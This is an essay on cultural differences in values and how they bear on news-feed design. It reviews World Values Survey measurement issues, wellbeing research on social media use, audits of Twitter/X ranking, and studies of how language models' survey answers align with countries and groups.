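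A person's country is a weak predictor of whether they trust the press, even where national averages are far apart. Hanitzsch and colleagues calculated that differences between countries accounted for only 11.9% of the variation in press trust, and nearly all the rest was among people within countries. In China 69.7% of respondents trusted the press, compared with 22.8% in the United States, which puts the two close to opposite ends of the table. Yet in a random pair with one person from each sample, the chance that the Chinese respondent trusted the press and the American did not would be only 54%. The two would agree in 39% of pairs, and in the other 7% only the American would trust it.

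Regions also differ. In the Greek survey, 21.2% of people in Attica, the region around Athens, said that most people can be trusted, compared with 5.5% in northern Greece. Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8* collects the impressions of students who conducted interviews across Indonesia. One student met a young adult in Banjarmasin, a city on Borneo, whose views were much more individualistic than he had expected. He concluded that assumptions about any region rarely hold.

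Averages by region, age and religion would describe individuals more closely than a national average, but they would still miss differences within each group. They are most useful for spotting a default that would suit almost nobody in a place, and for deciding where to do more detailed research.

### Whether an answer means the same thing everywhere

Comparing averages requires measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group compared. In a simple model, a person's answer depends on the underlying attitude like this:

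answer = a + b × attitude

Here *a* is the answer people give when the attitude is zero, and *b* is how much the answer rises for each one-point increase in the attitude. Suppose that people in two countries trust the press equally, at 5 on a true scale from 0 to 10, and that they answer on a scale from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). In both countries *b* is 0.3. In the first country *a* is 0, so the average answer is 1.5. In the second, where politeness discourages harsh answers, *a* is 0.6 and the average is 2.1. A researcher would report that the second country trusts its press more, although the whole difference comes from politeness.

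If *b* is the same everywhere, researchers have metric invariance and can compare relationships, such as how closely trust in the press follows trust in politicians. To compare averages, they also need *a* to be the same, which is called scalar invariance. Hanitzsch and colleagues established metric invariance for political trust, which they measured with three questions. Confidence in the press is measured with a single question, so the usual test can't be run on it, because that test checks how several questions fit together.

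Ranking countries by press trust assumes that "the press" means roughly the same thing to a Chinese respondent as to a Chilean one. Where the state owns the main newspapers, people may take the question to be about the government. Comparing a country with its own past is safer, since many local habits of answering surveys stay the same. The finding that trust fell in about half the countries is therefore more reliable than any ranking.

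The media questions have a similar problem. The catalogue's label for the social media question in China still names Facebook and Twitter, which China blocks, so anyone using that figure should first check what the interviewers read out. A Russian analysis of the fifth to seventh waves, also titled *World Values Survey*, attributed comparison problems to differences in how cultures interpret the values themselves.

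The survey's defenders point out that the map is stable, and random misunderstandings would hardly put countries in the same relative positions for forty years. This rules out random error, but a phrase that carries a different meaning in one language would bias that country's answers in every wave. Welzel and Inglehart have also argued that national averages are worth using because they predict other facts about countries, such as how democratic they are. That is a fair defence of the map as a tool for studying societies. It is less useful to a company that wants to know what its users meant by their answers, because a national average can predict democracy well even if respondents understood the question differently.

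### Answering a stranger's questions

To protect respondents, the World Values Survey requires interviewers to explain that taking part is voluntary and anonymous, that no answer is right or wrong, and that the project is independent of governments. If the state pays for the survey or carries it out, the team must write an introduction that does not pressure people to answer untruthfully. But interviewers may also carry letters from the local authorities, and they write down the household's address afterwards for quality control, so a cautious person might reasonably wonder who will see the form.

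One Indonesian interviewer noticed that some respondents gave "safe answers", as if they hesitated to say what they thought, and another's respondents often refused to answer political questions. People also adjust their answers where they have nothing to fear. In Greece, 92% said they always or usually vote, while official turnout in the June 2023 election was 53%. Out-of-date electoral rolls explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

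Fear could therefore inflate China's figure for press trust. But a high figure alone doesn't prove that people were afraid, since 73.8% of respondents in Japan and 68% in India also trusted the press. Egyptian respondents were evidently willing to criticise, since trust there fell from 64.5% to 41.7% around the Arab Spring. Another possible sign of fear is a very close link between trust in the press and trust in politicians, because people may be giving the same safe answer to both questions. That link is strongest in Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan, but it is also strong in the United States, where people are free to criticise either. The survey can't separate sincere trust from caution, so a company should be most careful with the survey's figures in countries where users have the fewest other ways to object.

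### What a purpose-built survey would ask

Pollsters can ask people what they want from the news as well as what they use. Mitchell, Simmons and colleagues (2018), in *Publics Globally Want Unbiased News Coverage*, reported that people around the world want politically balanced news and don't think their own media do very well at it. That is a start, although "balanced" is as ambiguous as "diverse". A survey for a curation system would need more specific questions:

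1. How much time did you spend on this app yesterday, and how much would you have liked to spend?
2. Here are a report of an air strike, a friend's bad news, a talk on forgiveness and an argument against your own view. Which should come first, and which should be left out?
3. Which things that you saw last week do you wish you had not seen, and why?
4. How do you want to feel, and what do you want to be able to do, after half an hour of reading?
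5. Should the app recommend a true story about a singer's failing marriage to people who want to read it?
6. Would you want your answer to apply only to you, to your children, or to everyone?
7. Who should choose the settings for people who never change them: the company, the government, religious leaders, an elected panel of users, or somebody else?

The sixth question matters most for choosing a default because it separates people who avoid gossip out of personal preference from people who think gossip wrongs the singer.

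Researchers would also need to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Interviewers could describe the same fictional person to everyone, such as a man who reads accurate news for four hours a night and sleeps badly, and ask how healthy his habits are. If people in one country rate his habits two points higher than people in another, researchers can account for that difference when comparing how respondents rate their own.

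On sensitive subjects, researchers can use a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "the government should have no say in what news people see". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half the second group agrees with the sensitive statement, and in most cases the interviewer can't tell who does.

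The survey should include extra interviews with religious and linguistic minorities and interview the same people again later. Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes a Dutch project that puts the existing questionnaire, including its questions on news use, to the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. Repeated interviews would show whether people's idea of a good information diet changes after a year on a particular feed.

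## Whether wellbeing data can settle which diet is healthy

A company could try out different feeds, measure how people's lives go on each, and make the best one the default, instead of asking people what a good information diet is. It would not have to choose between the Buddha and Mencius, because the question would be empirical, like how much vitamin C people need.

The proposal needs a measure of how well a life is going. The usual one is life evaluation, a person's rating of their life as a whole, typically from 0 to 10. In the Gallup World Poll, about 1,000 people in each country each year imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and say where they stand on it. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) brings together studies from several teams that compare such ratings with social media use.

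### Hours, activities and platforms

Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, found that people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. But in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, young people's life evaluations fell by an average of 0.86 points, ranging from 0.62 in Australia to 1.14 in Canada.

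The presence of social media alone can't explain this difference. In 2022, more than 95% of under-25s in those four countries had used it in the past month, but so had 90% of those in Latin America, where young people's life evaluations had risen.

The amount and type of use may matter more. In 2022 the international school survey PISA asked 15-year-olds in 47 countries how satisfied they were with life and how long they spent on seven internet activities on a weekday. Life satisfaction was highest among those who spent less than an hour on social media, gaming or browsing for fun, and it fell as the hours rose, especially for girls. Life satisfaction peaked at one to three hours for communication, news, learning and making content, then fell more slowly.

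Girls in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap for boys there was almost half a point. In the other 35 countries, it was about half a point for girls and close to zero for boys.

A company shouldn't copy a one-hour limit from these figures. Pupils often do several things at once, and their hours for the seven activities added up to more than three times what they reported elsewhere in the survey. A one-hour limit would also interrupt most adolescents, since they average 2.5 hours a day on social media, according to an estimate cited in the Wellbeing Research Centre's press release *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026).

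The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not ask their pupils about life satisfaction in that survey, so Helliwell and colleagues applied the relationship they had found in the United Kingdom and Ireland to American hours of use. Heavier American use explained only 8% of the extra fall in the United States for girls and 5% for boys.

Pupils' life satisfaction was much more closely linked to their sense of belonging at school than to their social media use. Among girls in the 47 countries, the correlation with life satisfaction was 0.339 for belonging and −0.084 for hours on social media. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation each measure has in common with life satisfaction, about 11.5% for belonging and 0.7% for social media. In the whole sample, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from low to high belonging (the 10th to the 90th percentile)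 was six times the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use. For girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, it was four times as large. Both links probably overstate the effects, since happy pupils are also more likely to feel that they belong and unhappy ones may turn to social media.

Surveys in Latin America linked different platforms to different levels of wellbeing. In Mexico, people who often used WhatsApp and Facebook tended to be more satisfied with their lives, while those who often used X, Instagram and TikTok tended to have more negative emotions and mental health problems. Helliwell and colleagues call the first two social connection platforms and the other three algorithmic content platforms. In 11 of the 17 countries studied, using social connection platforms had the more favourable link with life satisfaction, and the difference was statistically significant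 in five. Algorithmic content platforms had no significant advantage in any country.

This contrast supports helping people keep in touch, but it is weak evidence about ranking. The social connection platforms include Facebook, whose feed is also ranked by software. People also choose their platforms, and someone with a large, close family has more reason to use WhatsApp. In six of the 17 countries, the algorithmic platforms also had a significant positive link with life satisfaction.

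### Whether heavy use causes the harm

The editors of the World Happiness Report asked two leading critics of social media to make their case. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes...*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) make two separate claims. They argue that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents, and that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries. They acknowledge that the second claim is harder to prove.

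Some of their evidence concerns direct harm. In a survey inside Instagram, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week. A company doesn't need data on life satisfaction to know this is bad, and none of the traditions compared here would defend it.

The dispute is mainly about depression and anxiety. In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. Haidt and Rausch cite 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants as evidence that social media use causes some of this harm. People who cut down or stopped improved by 0.19 standard deviations on depression, 0.28 on anxiety and 0.22 on wellbeing.

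Haidt and Rausch argue that these effects, though they look small, would matter across a population. Scores on a common wellbeing scale average about 51, with a standard deviation of 7, and a score below 41 can indicate probable depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people fall below 41. If everyone improved by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points, about 5% would fall below 41, roughly a third fewer.

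That calculation assumes that everybody improves equally and that results from volunteers apply to whole populations. Participants also knew they had cut down, so some may have felt better because they expected to. But the trials may also underestimate the benefit, because the participants' friends were still online. In one American study, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but said they would pay to give it up if most others on their campus did too. A setting that one student switches on for herself doesn't change whether the others keep using the app.

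Researchers also get different answers from similar studies. Chris Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that people felt worse after breaks from social media of less than a week and better after longer ones. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a combined measure of wellbeing, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. The combined measure included social wellbeing, which social media may improve. A company that cared only about anxiety would therefore reach a different conclusion from the same data than one that also counted friendship.

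*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examined how three American bodies had turned this research into advice. Only four of the 617 academic articles they cited appeared in the advice of all three. Of the 355 articles mainly about the effects of social media, only 59 used methods that could plausibly support a claim about causes. Some citations were wrong. For example, the American Psychological Association supported a claim about the dangers of endless scrolling with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that drew no conclusions about social media.

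This criticism concerns how organisations use evidence, and it doesn't show that social media is safe. The National Academies concluded that the research did not establish a change in adolescent health across the population, while the Surgeon General's office concluded that it did not establish that social media was safe enough. Both can be true, because the two bodies disagreed about who had to prove what.

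Haidt and Rausch defend a low standard of proof by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. If social media turns out to be safe, a ban for under-16s will have made children wait a few years for an account, but if it is dangerous, doing nothing will have harmed millions. Waiting would be harder on some children than on others. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski note warnings that age limits could harm young people who benefit from connecting with others online, and a gay teenager whose family wants him to keep quiet may be one of them. Even the choice of how much evidence to demand depends on how much weight people give to such losses.

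### Compulsive use in 43 countries

Time spent online is a crude measure, since an hour can be spent calling a grandmother or struggling to put the phone down. *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing* (Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues, 2026) used surveys of 331,240 adolescents aged 11 to 16 in 43 countries. The surveys asked about nine signs of problematic use, such as neglecting hobbies, lying about time online and failing to cut down.

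In every country, adolescents with more of these signs had lower life evaluations and more complaints such as low mood and poor sleep. Each additional sign was associated with a life evaluation up to about 0.25 points lower in countries such as Hungary and Sweden, but only 0.06 to 0.11 points lower in Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Turkey. Gracia and colleagues controlled for how often the adolescents used social media, so the signs measure something besides frequency. The link with life evaluation was generally stronger for adolescents from poorer families, and both links were stronger in 2022 than in 2018.

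This is some of the best evidence for acting on compulsion rather than on time alone, but it doesn't establish what causes what. One of the nine signs is using social media to escape negative feelings, so the scale partly measures unhappiness. Another is serious conflict with parents or siblings over social media. Two girls with the same habits may get different scores because one has stricter parents, so a seemingly neutral scale also reflects family values.

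### The same habit with different results

The link between internet use and wellbeing varies within countries as well as between them. In a World Happiness Report chapter on 30 European countries, Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy estimate that internet use strongly reduces the wellbeing of people born since the late 1990s and slightly improves that of baby boomers. They also find that internet use does more harm when social media use is common among a person's peers.

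These differences don't prove relativism. A doctor may give a child a smaller dose than an adult without changing her idea of health. Similarly, a company could use life evaluation as its standard everywhere and still set a stricter limit in Hungary than in Georgia, if it had good evidence that the same use did more harm there.

The company would also need to know why the effects differed. Suppose a girl in a strict town reads about women who went to university. Her family punishes her for asking to go, and her rating of her life falls from 6 to 4. A system that optimised that rating would stop showing her such articles, although her family caused much of the harm. The fall in her rating can't settle whether the company should leave the articles in her feed, as a liberal would say, or should never have shown them, as some communities would say.

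National averages also hide differences between individuals. In their chapter of the World Happiness Report, Twenge, Diomino and Rio found that the heaviest users, especially boys, were more likely than light users to report very low life satisfaction, but also more likely to rate their lives a perfect 10. A strict limit based on the average would therefore restrict some of the most satisfied boys in the survey.

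### Life evaluation as a value choice

Helliwell and colleagues have a good reply to the charge that they impose an ideal, because they let people judge their own lives. A monk and a banker can have different ideas of the best possible life. The researchers don't rank countries by an index of income, health and freedom, because they would then have to decide what belonged in it. People also don't simply get used to whatever happens to them. In Afghanistan, people gave their lives extremely low ratings, averaging 1.26 among women and 1.63 among men.

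But letting each person judge their own life is close to the liberal account of a good information diet. A Buddhist may think that craving has distorted the person's judgement, and a Christian may think that a contented man who ignores his neighbour is living badly. On the ladder, respondents also rate only their own lives. If a million people enjoy a video of a stranger's humiliation, their ratings may stay the same or rise slightly, and the stranger's fall from 7 to 2 would barely change the average.

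Averaging wellbeing scores involves a further choice. Suppose one feed leaves two people at 5 each, and another leaves one at 3 and the other at 8. The second feed has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, but a company that cares most about the worse-off person would choose the first. Some economists also doubt that a step from 3 to 4 is the same improvement as a step from 7 to 8, although others have found the steps roughly equal.

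The question may also direct people's attention to some parts of life more than others. Nilsson and colleagues (2024), whom Helliwell and colleagues cite among the critics, found that the ladder makes people think about power and wealth. According to a comment published by the World Wellbeing Panel, most current measures suit particular cultures and could bias policy against others.

Even people who trust their own judgement may not want what raises their life satisfaction rating. In his chapter of the World Happiness Report, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes people who were happier after a month without Facebook but still wanted to be paid a significant sum to stay off it for another month. Sunstein suspects that many people use social media because others do. Some of them may also value knowing what is happening, even when it upsets them. Someone who believes in democracy would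 say that citizens should know about an air strike their government ordered, and it would be odd to hide the report because readers rated their lives 0.1 points lower after reading it.

### Prayer and memorisation

*Are big tech's attention algorithms undermining our ability to focus during prayer?* (2025), an opinion article in the Emirati newspaper *The National*, argues that Western researchers overlook what matters in the Gulf. Observant Muslims pray five times a day and aim for *khushu*, a state of piety, focus and clarity of mind. The writer fears that endless scrolling is destroying *khushu*, and asks whether feeds also make it harder to memorise the Qur'an. He adds that visitors to the *majlis*, a traditional gathering, now sit in silence looking at their phones. He wants Gulf scholars to lead the research and suggests that they consider phone lockboxes for the *majlis* and signal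 jammers for mosques.

The article offers no measurements, and it overstates how much the damage in the Gulf differs from that in the West. The findings on school belonging suggest that researchers elsewhere also care about what happens when people stop paying attention to each other. The World Happiness Report's chapter on the Middle East and North Africa finds that youth wellbeing there has not fallen, although heavy users report more stress and depressive symptoms. It also finds that less religious people are more likely to be heavy users. Religious practice may keep people off their phones or, as the writer fears, phones may weaken religious practice.

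His complaint about outcomes is sound even if his predictions are wrong. Imagine a man who rates his life at 7 and can recite long passages of the Qur'an. After three years of scrolling, he has forgotten most of them and his mind wanders when he prays, but this no longer bothers him and he still rates his life at 7. His life evaluation shows no loss, but he would once have called the change a disaster, and many Muslims still would.

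Researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of Muslim volunteers to give up feeds for two months, then compare them with the other volunteers on how many Quran verses they remembered and how often they said their minds wandered in prayer. The results would be useful to a Muslim choosing her own feed settings and to a company offering them, but they wouldn't show that a company should give recitation any weight in an atheist's feed.

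### What a company could do with the figures

The evidence is strong enough to justify warning adolescents and their parents about very heavy use, and setting a default stopping point for adolescents who scroll for many hours a day. The case is strongest where a young person has tried to cut down and failed. It also rests on the modest value judgement that depression and lost sleep are bad for a 13-year-old. Australia went further in December 2025, when it raised the minimum age for ten platforms to 16. Haidt and Rausch support that policy, but the trials they cite tested cutting down or stopping rather than a national age limit.

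Such data are much less useful for deciding what should fill the remaining time. PISA counts "news" as a single activity, so a pupil who reads about an air strike would give the same answer as one who reads about a singer's marriage. Most of the studies also concern adolescents, and a stopping point that suits a 13-year-old girl could insult a retired man who enjoys his four hours.

A company that wanted better evidence could randomly assign whole schools, with the consent of pupils and parents, to a feed that ends after a set time. Because whole schools would be assigned, the results would include some of the effects friends have on one another. Researchers could measure sleep, depression, life satisfaction and belonging over a year, along with outcomes local families chose in advance, such as concentration in prayer or time with grandparents. If the pupils slept better but lost touch with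 cousins abroad, the company would still have to decide which mattered more.

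## Checking which values feeds and language models already favour

Before changing a feed, a company needs to know which values it already favours. The people who built it may not know, because those values emerge from dozens of ranking weights and from how users respond. An audit therefore starts by comparing what the feed showed people with what they would have seen under another ranking rule.

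### One person, two feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then viewed all of these tweets in shuffled order and said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

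The audit uses the chronological feed as a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see many angry posts under almost any rule, so the audit measures only the anger that the ranking adds.

The average tweet in the engagement feed expressed more anger than the average chronological one, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the engagement tweets, but also happier. Overall, they wanted the engagement tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06), so the engagement feed went against their considered preferences mainly on politics, where they wanted its tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18).

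The researchers also built a third feed from what participants said they wanted. They scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. A liberal might accept this feed because people asked for it, while Leo XIV would see a bubble of easy consensus. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side. In adding that rule, the researchers made a value choice on the users' behalf.

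About half of the tweets available for the third feed came from the engagement ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours people who post often and already reflects some effects of the ranking, which influences whom people follow and what authors learn to write.

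### Which values X's ranking promotes

Anger and partisanship cover only part of what the moral traditions care about. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader list, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values. The current version has 19 values, including tradition, caring and achievement. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

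In September and October 2024, the researchers collected feeds from 715 American users of X. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

The ranking promoted posts that expressed obedience to rules, the security of society, and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. We can't tell from the label "tradition" alone whether a Confucian would welcome more of these posts, because a post can express tradition by describing a grandmother's funeral or by angrily criticising neighbours who skipped it.

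Epstein and colleagues also asked participants about their own values and compared these with the feed's values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from accounts people followed correlated modestly with their own (0.30), while the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation (−0.15). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

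Replies may explain the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and in the August 2026 weights the ratio was still ten. A post that annoys people could therefore get replies, be shown to more people it annoys, and get still more replies. The evidence for this loop is thin, because the researchers had only 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement. X could test it by cutting the reply weight for a random group of users and repeating the audit.

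### Whether a click means the same everywhere

Both audits covered only Americans. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), an earlier study of Facebook and Twitter, cautions that its results may not hold in other countries or at other times, since American politics is unusually polarised.

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai's group at Stanford compared Twitter users in the United States and Japan. *Social Media Users Produce More Affect That Supports Cultural Values* (Hsu, Niiya and colleagues, 2021) found that people mostly post the kinds of emotion their culture prizes. According to Stanford News (2021), Americans produced more positive posts, while Japanese users produced more low-arousal posts, which are calm or weary rather than excited or furious. The pattern held whether people were posting about personal matters, entertainment or politics.

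However, users were most influenced by other people's posts when the emotions in them violated the users' cultural values, which means negative posts for Americans and posts expressing high-arousal emotions for Japanese users. If people also click on such posts, a ranking trained on clicks would push American feeds towards negative emotion and Japanese feeds towards excitement, and both away from the emotions people value. Hsu and colleagues studied users rather than rankings, so somebody would still have to audit a Japanese feed to find out whether this happens there.

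The same strength of feeling may also be ordinary in one country and unusual in another. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2025) reports that American Twitter users wrote with more emotional intensity than Chinese Weibo users, whether the subject was pleasant or not. The platforms differ in more than their users' nationality, but a filter that demoted every post above a fixed intensity would probably still affect more American posts than Chinese ones.

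An example with invented probabilities shows how this could change a ranking. Suppose X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply apply in every country. In one country, a poem that readers love has a 12% chance of a like, and an insulting post has a 1% chance of a reply. The poem scores 0.06 and the insult scores 0.05, so the poem ranks first. In a second country, readers love the poem just as much but press "like" half as often because public praise embarrasses them. The poem now scores 0.03, and the insult ranks first.

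This is the measurement invariance problem again, with clicks in place of survey answers. A company can check for it by asking people in each country whether they want more posts like the ones they recently liked, replied to or watched. If Brazilians tend to say yes about posts they replied to and Koreans tend to say no, a single worldwide weight for replies is wrong in at least one of those countries.

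### The survey test for language models

Software that ranks posts increasingly relies on language models to label them. A model that marks a comment as "respectful" applies some standard of respect, and an assistant that picks sources applies some standard of importance. Cheaper models make it practical to label every post on a platform. In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe AI released JEV, which returns a probability for each of several fixed options and never writes text. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reports that researchers were testing it as an inexpensive judge within weeks.

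To find out whose values a model reflects, researchers usually give it questions from a survey and compare its answers with those of a country's respondents. Suppose the question is how much confidence people have in the press, and the answers are as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 10% | 0% |
| Quite a lot | 30% | 70% |
| Not very much | 40% | 30% |
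| None at all | 20% | 0% |

The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting that would turn one column into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by one step costs 0.1, and moving them two steps costs 0.2. The quick way to calculate it is to add up each column from the top and compare the running totals:

distance = (|0.10 − 0| + |0.40 − 0.70| + |0.80 − 1.00|) ÷ 3 = 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20

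Dividing by 3, the largest possible total with four answers, puts the result between 0 and 1. Cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match a population's, is then 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Researchers repeat this for every question and average the scores.

The measure has two quirks. A model allowed only one answer can't match the spread of opinion in a divided country. Here the closest answer is "not very much", which still leaves a distance of 0.23. And an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anybody's, so a model can score quite well by giving middling answers.

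The best-known early result comes from *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024). *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarises it as finding that five GPT models all gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, but their answers still leaned Western.

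Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, gave several models 144 questions from the World Values Survey and asked each what percentage of people would choose each answer. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States (0.90) and Chile (0.89), and was furthest from Egypt and Myanmar (both 0.79). Although it is a Chinese model, it was not especially close to China. These scores all look high, so the researchers also compared the model with a simple baseline, the average of all countries' answers. For most countries, this average was the better match.

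### Asking a model to predict, or to take part

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the way a prompt indicates a country affects a model's answers. They gave 101 questions from the survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. In one version of the prompt, the local language was the only cue. The other versions said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

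The table shows how much alignment changed compared with the model's ordinary answers in English. A positive number means the answers moved closer to the country's.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
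| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it cut the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Gemini's gain was slightly larger but is less impressive, because the researchers could recover a usable answer to only 79% of the questions. The distances look worse than those of Liu and colleagues partly because each model gave a single answer, which can't match the range of answers in a population that disagrees.

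The two studies seem to conflict over language. Liu and colleagues found that asking questions in the local language usually helped, but in the other study it slightly hurt the results for three of the four models. The results probably differ because one team asked the models for percentages and the other asked for an answer. A company shouldn't assume that translating its instructions will make a model's judgements more local.

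The improvement was also uneven. All four models moved closest to people's answers on religion. They did much worse on trust in institutions, which was their weakest topic and the one most closely related to news, since it includes confidence in the press. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would trust institutions far more than they reported, and it did not predict the unusually high trust in China.

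The wide gap between the second and last columns leaves a curator with a difficult choice. When told that a user is Jordanian, an assistant may barely change its answers, even though the same model can predict a typical Jordanian's answers fairly well. Using that prediction would make the assistant more "Jordanian", but it would also treat this user as typical. Wedgwood and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better, and they warn that a high alignment score doesn't make a model's answer right.

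### Whose answers within a country

A model can match a country overall and still favour some of its people over others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times, in English, and used its most common answer.

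The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, more money and less religion. Among religious groups, the models matched Protestants best and Muslims worst, with a gap of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09. The gaps are small on any one question but all run in the same direction. If a model with this lean decided which posts were "constructive", it might regularly favour the way a Swedish graduate argues over the way a religious Bulgarian without a degree does.

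Country and social group together explained 28% to 43% of the differences in how well a model matched individuals. As with trust in the press, most of the variation was therefore between people a company would put in the same category.

Wightman and colleagues also dropped eight questions because at least one model refused to answer them. Most concerned controversial subjects or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions on which values are most likely to clash. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, but its tendency to choose the middle of the scale may have raised its score.

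### When a better match flattens people

A company that dislikes the values its model favours can retrain the model on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six small open models. They told each model to answer as a particular person, such as a female Chinese teacher, and scored how closely its answers matched those of real respondents in 14 countries. They also measured diversity, the average difference between the answers a model gave for people from different countries.

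Training raised every model's alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but it lowered every model's diversity, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Diversity among the human respondents was 37.9. They gave an average of 3.6 different answers to a question, while the trained models gave between one and two.

One question was about trust in people of another nationality. Just over half of the respondents said they trusted them somewhat. Nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, whichever person they were supposed to represent. That answer lies between the more trusting and less trusting ones, so the training gave it partial credit against nearly every respondent's answer, even though most respondents disagreed with it.

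Zhang and colleagues tested only one training method, and only on small models, so the effect may be weaker in the largest models. But any company that trains for average alignment alone has the same incentive. A flattened model used in a feed would give a Nigerian trader and a Uruguayan nurse much the same selection, while the company's own score for cultural fit would improve.

Training for one group can also harm another. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10, for 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. A Polish model, Bielik, did worst on five American groups. The researchers trained it for 14 minutes on those groups' answers to questions unrelated to religion, and the gap between its answers and theirs on the question about God fell by 17%.

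The model's distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50%. The training had pushed its answers upwards for everyone, which brought them closer to those of Americans and Slovaks but further from those of the Chinese, half of whom answer 1. Before the training, the five worst-matched groups were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people. The average change across the 58 groups outside the training was too small to be statistically significant, because the Slovak gains offset the Chinese losses. This was a single question in three countries, but it is a good reason to check results group by group.

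A locally built model may not solve the problem either. Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba built in China, matched Chinese respondents less well than the other two models, and the same kind of training worsened the match for four of the five Chinese groups the researchers tried to help.

### Why survey answers may not predict what a model selects

A model could match Jordanians' answers to every survey question about God, work and family and still choose poor articles for a Jordanian's feed, since the survey has no questions about articles. Article selection also depends on things that no opinion question covers, such as which sources the model can find, how well each headline is written and how long each piece is. A model might rate religion as very important to its user and still choose ten articles from English-language news agencies because those were the easiest to find.

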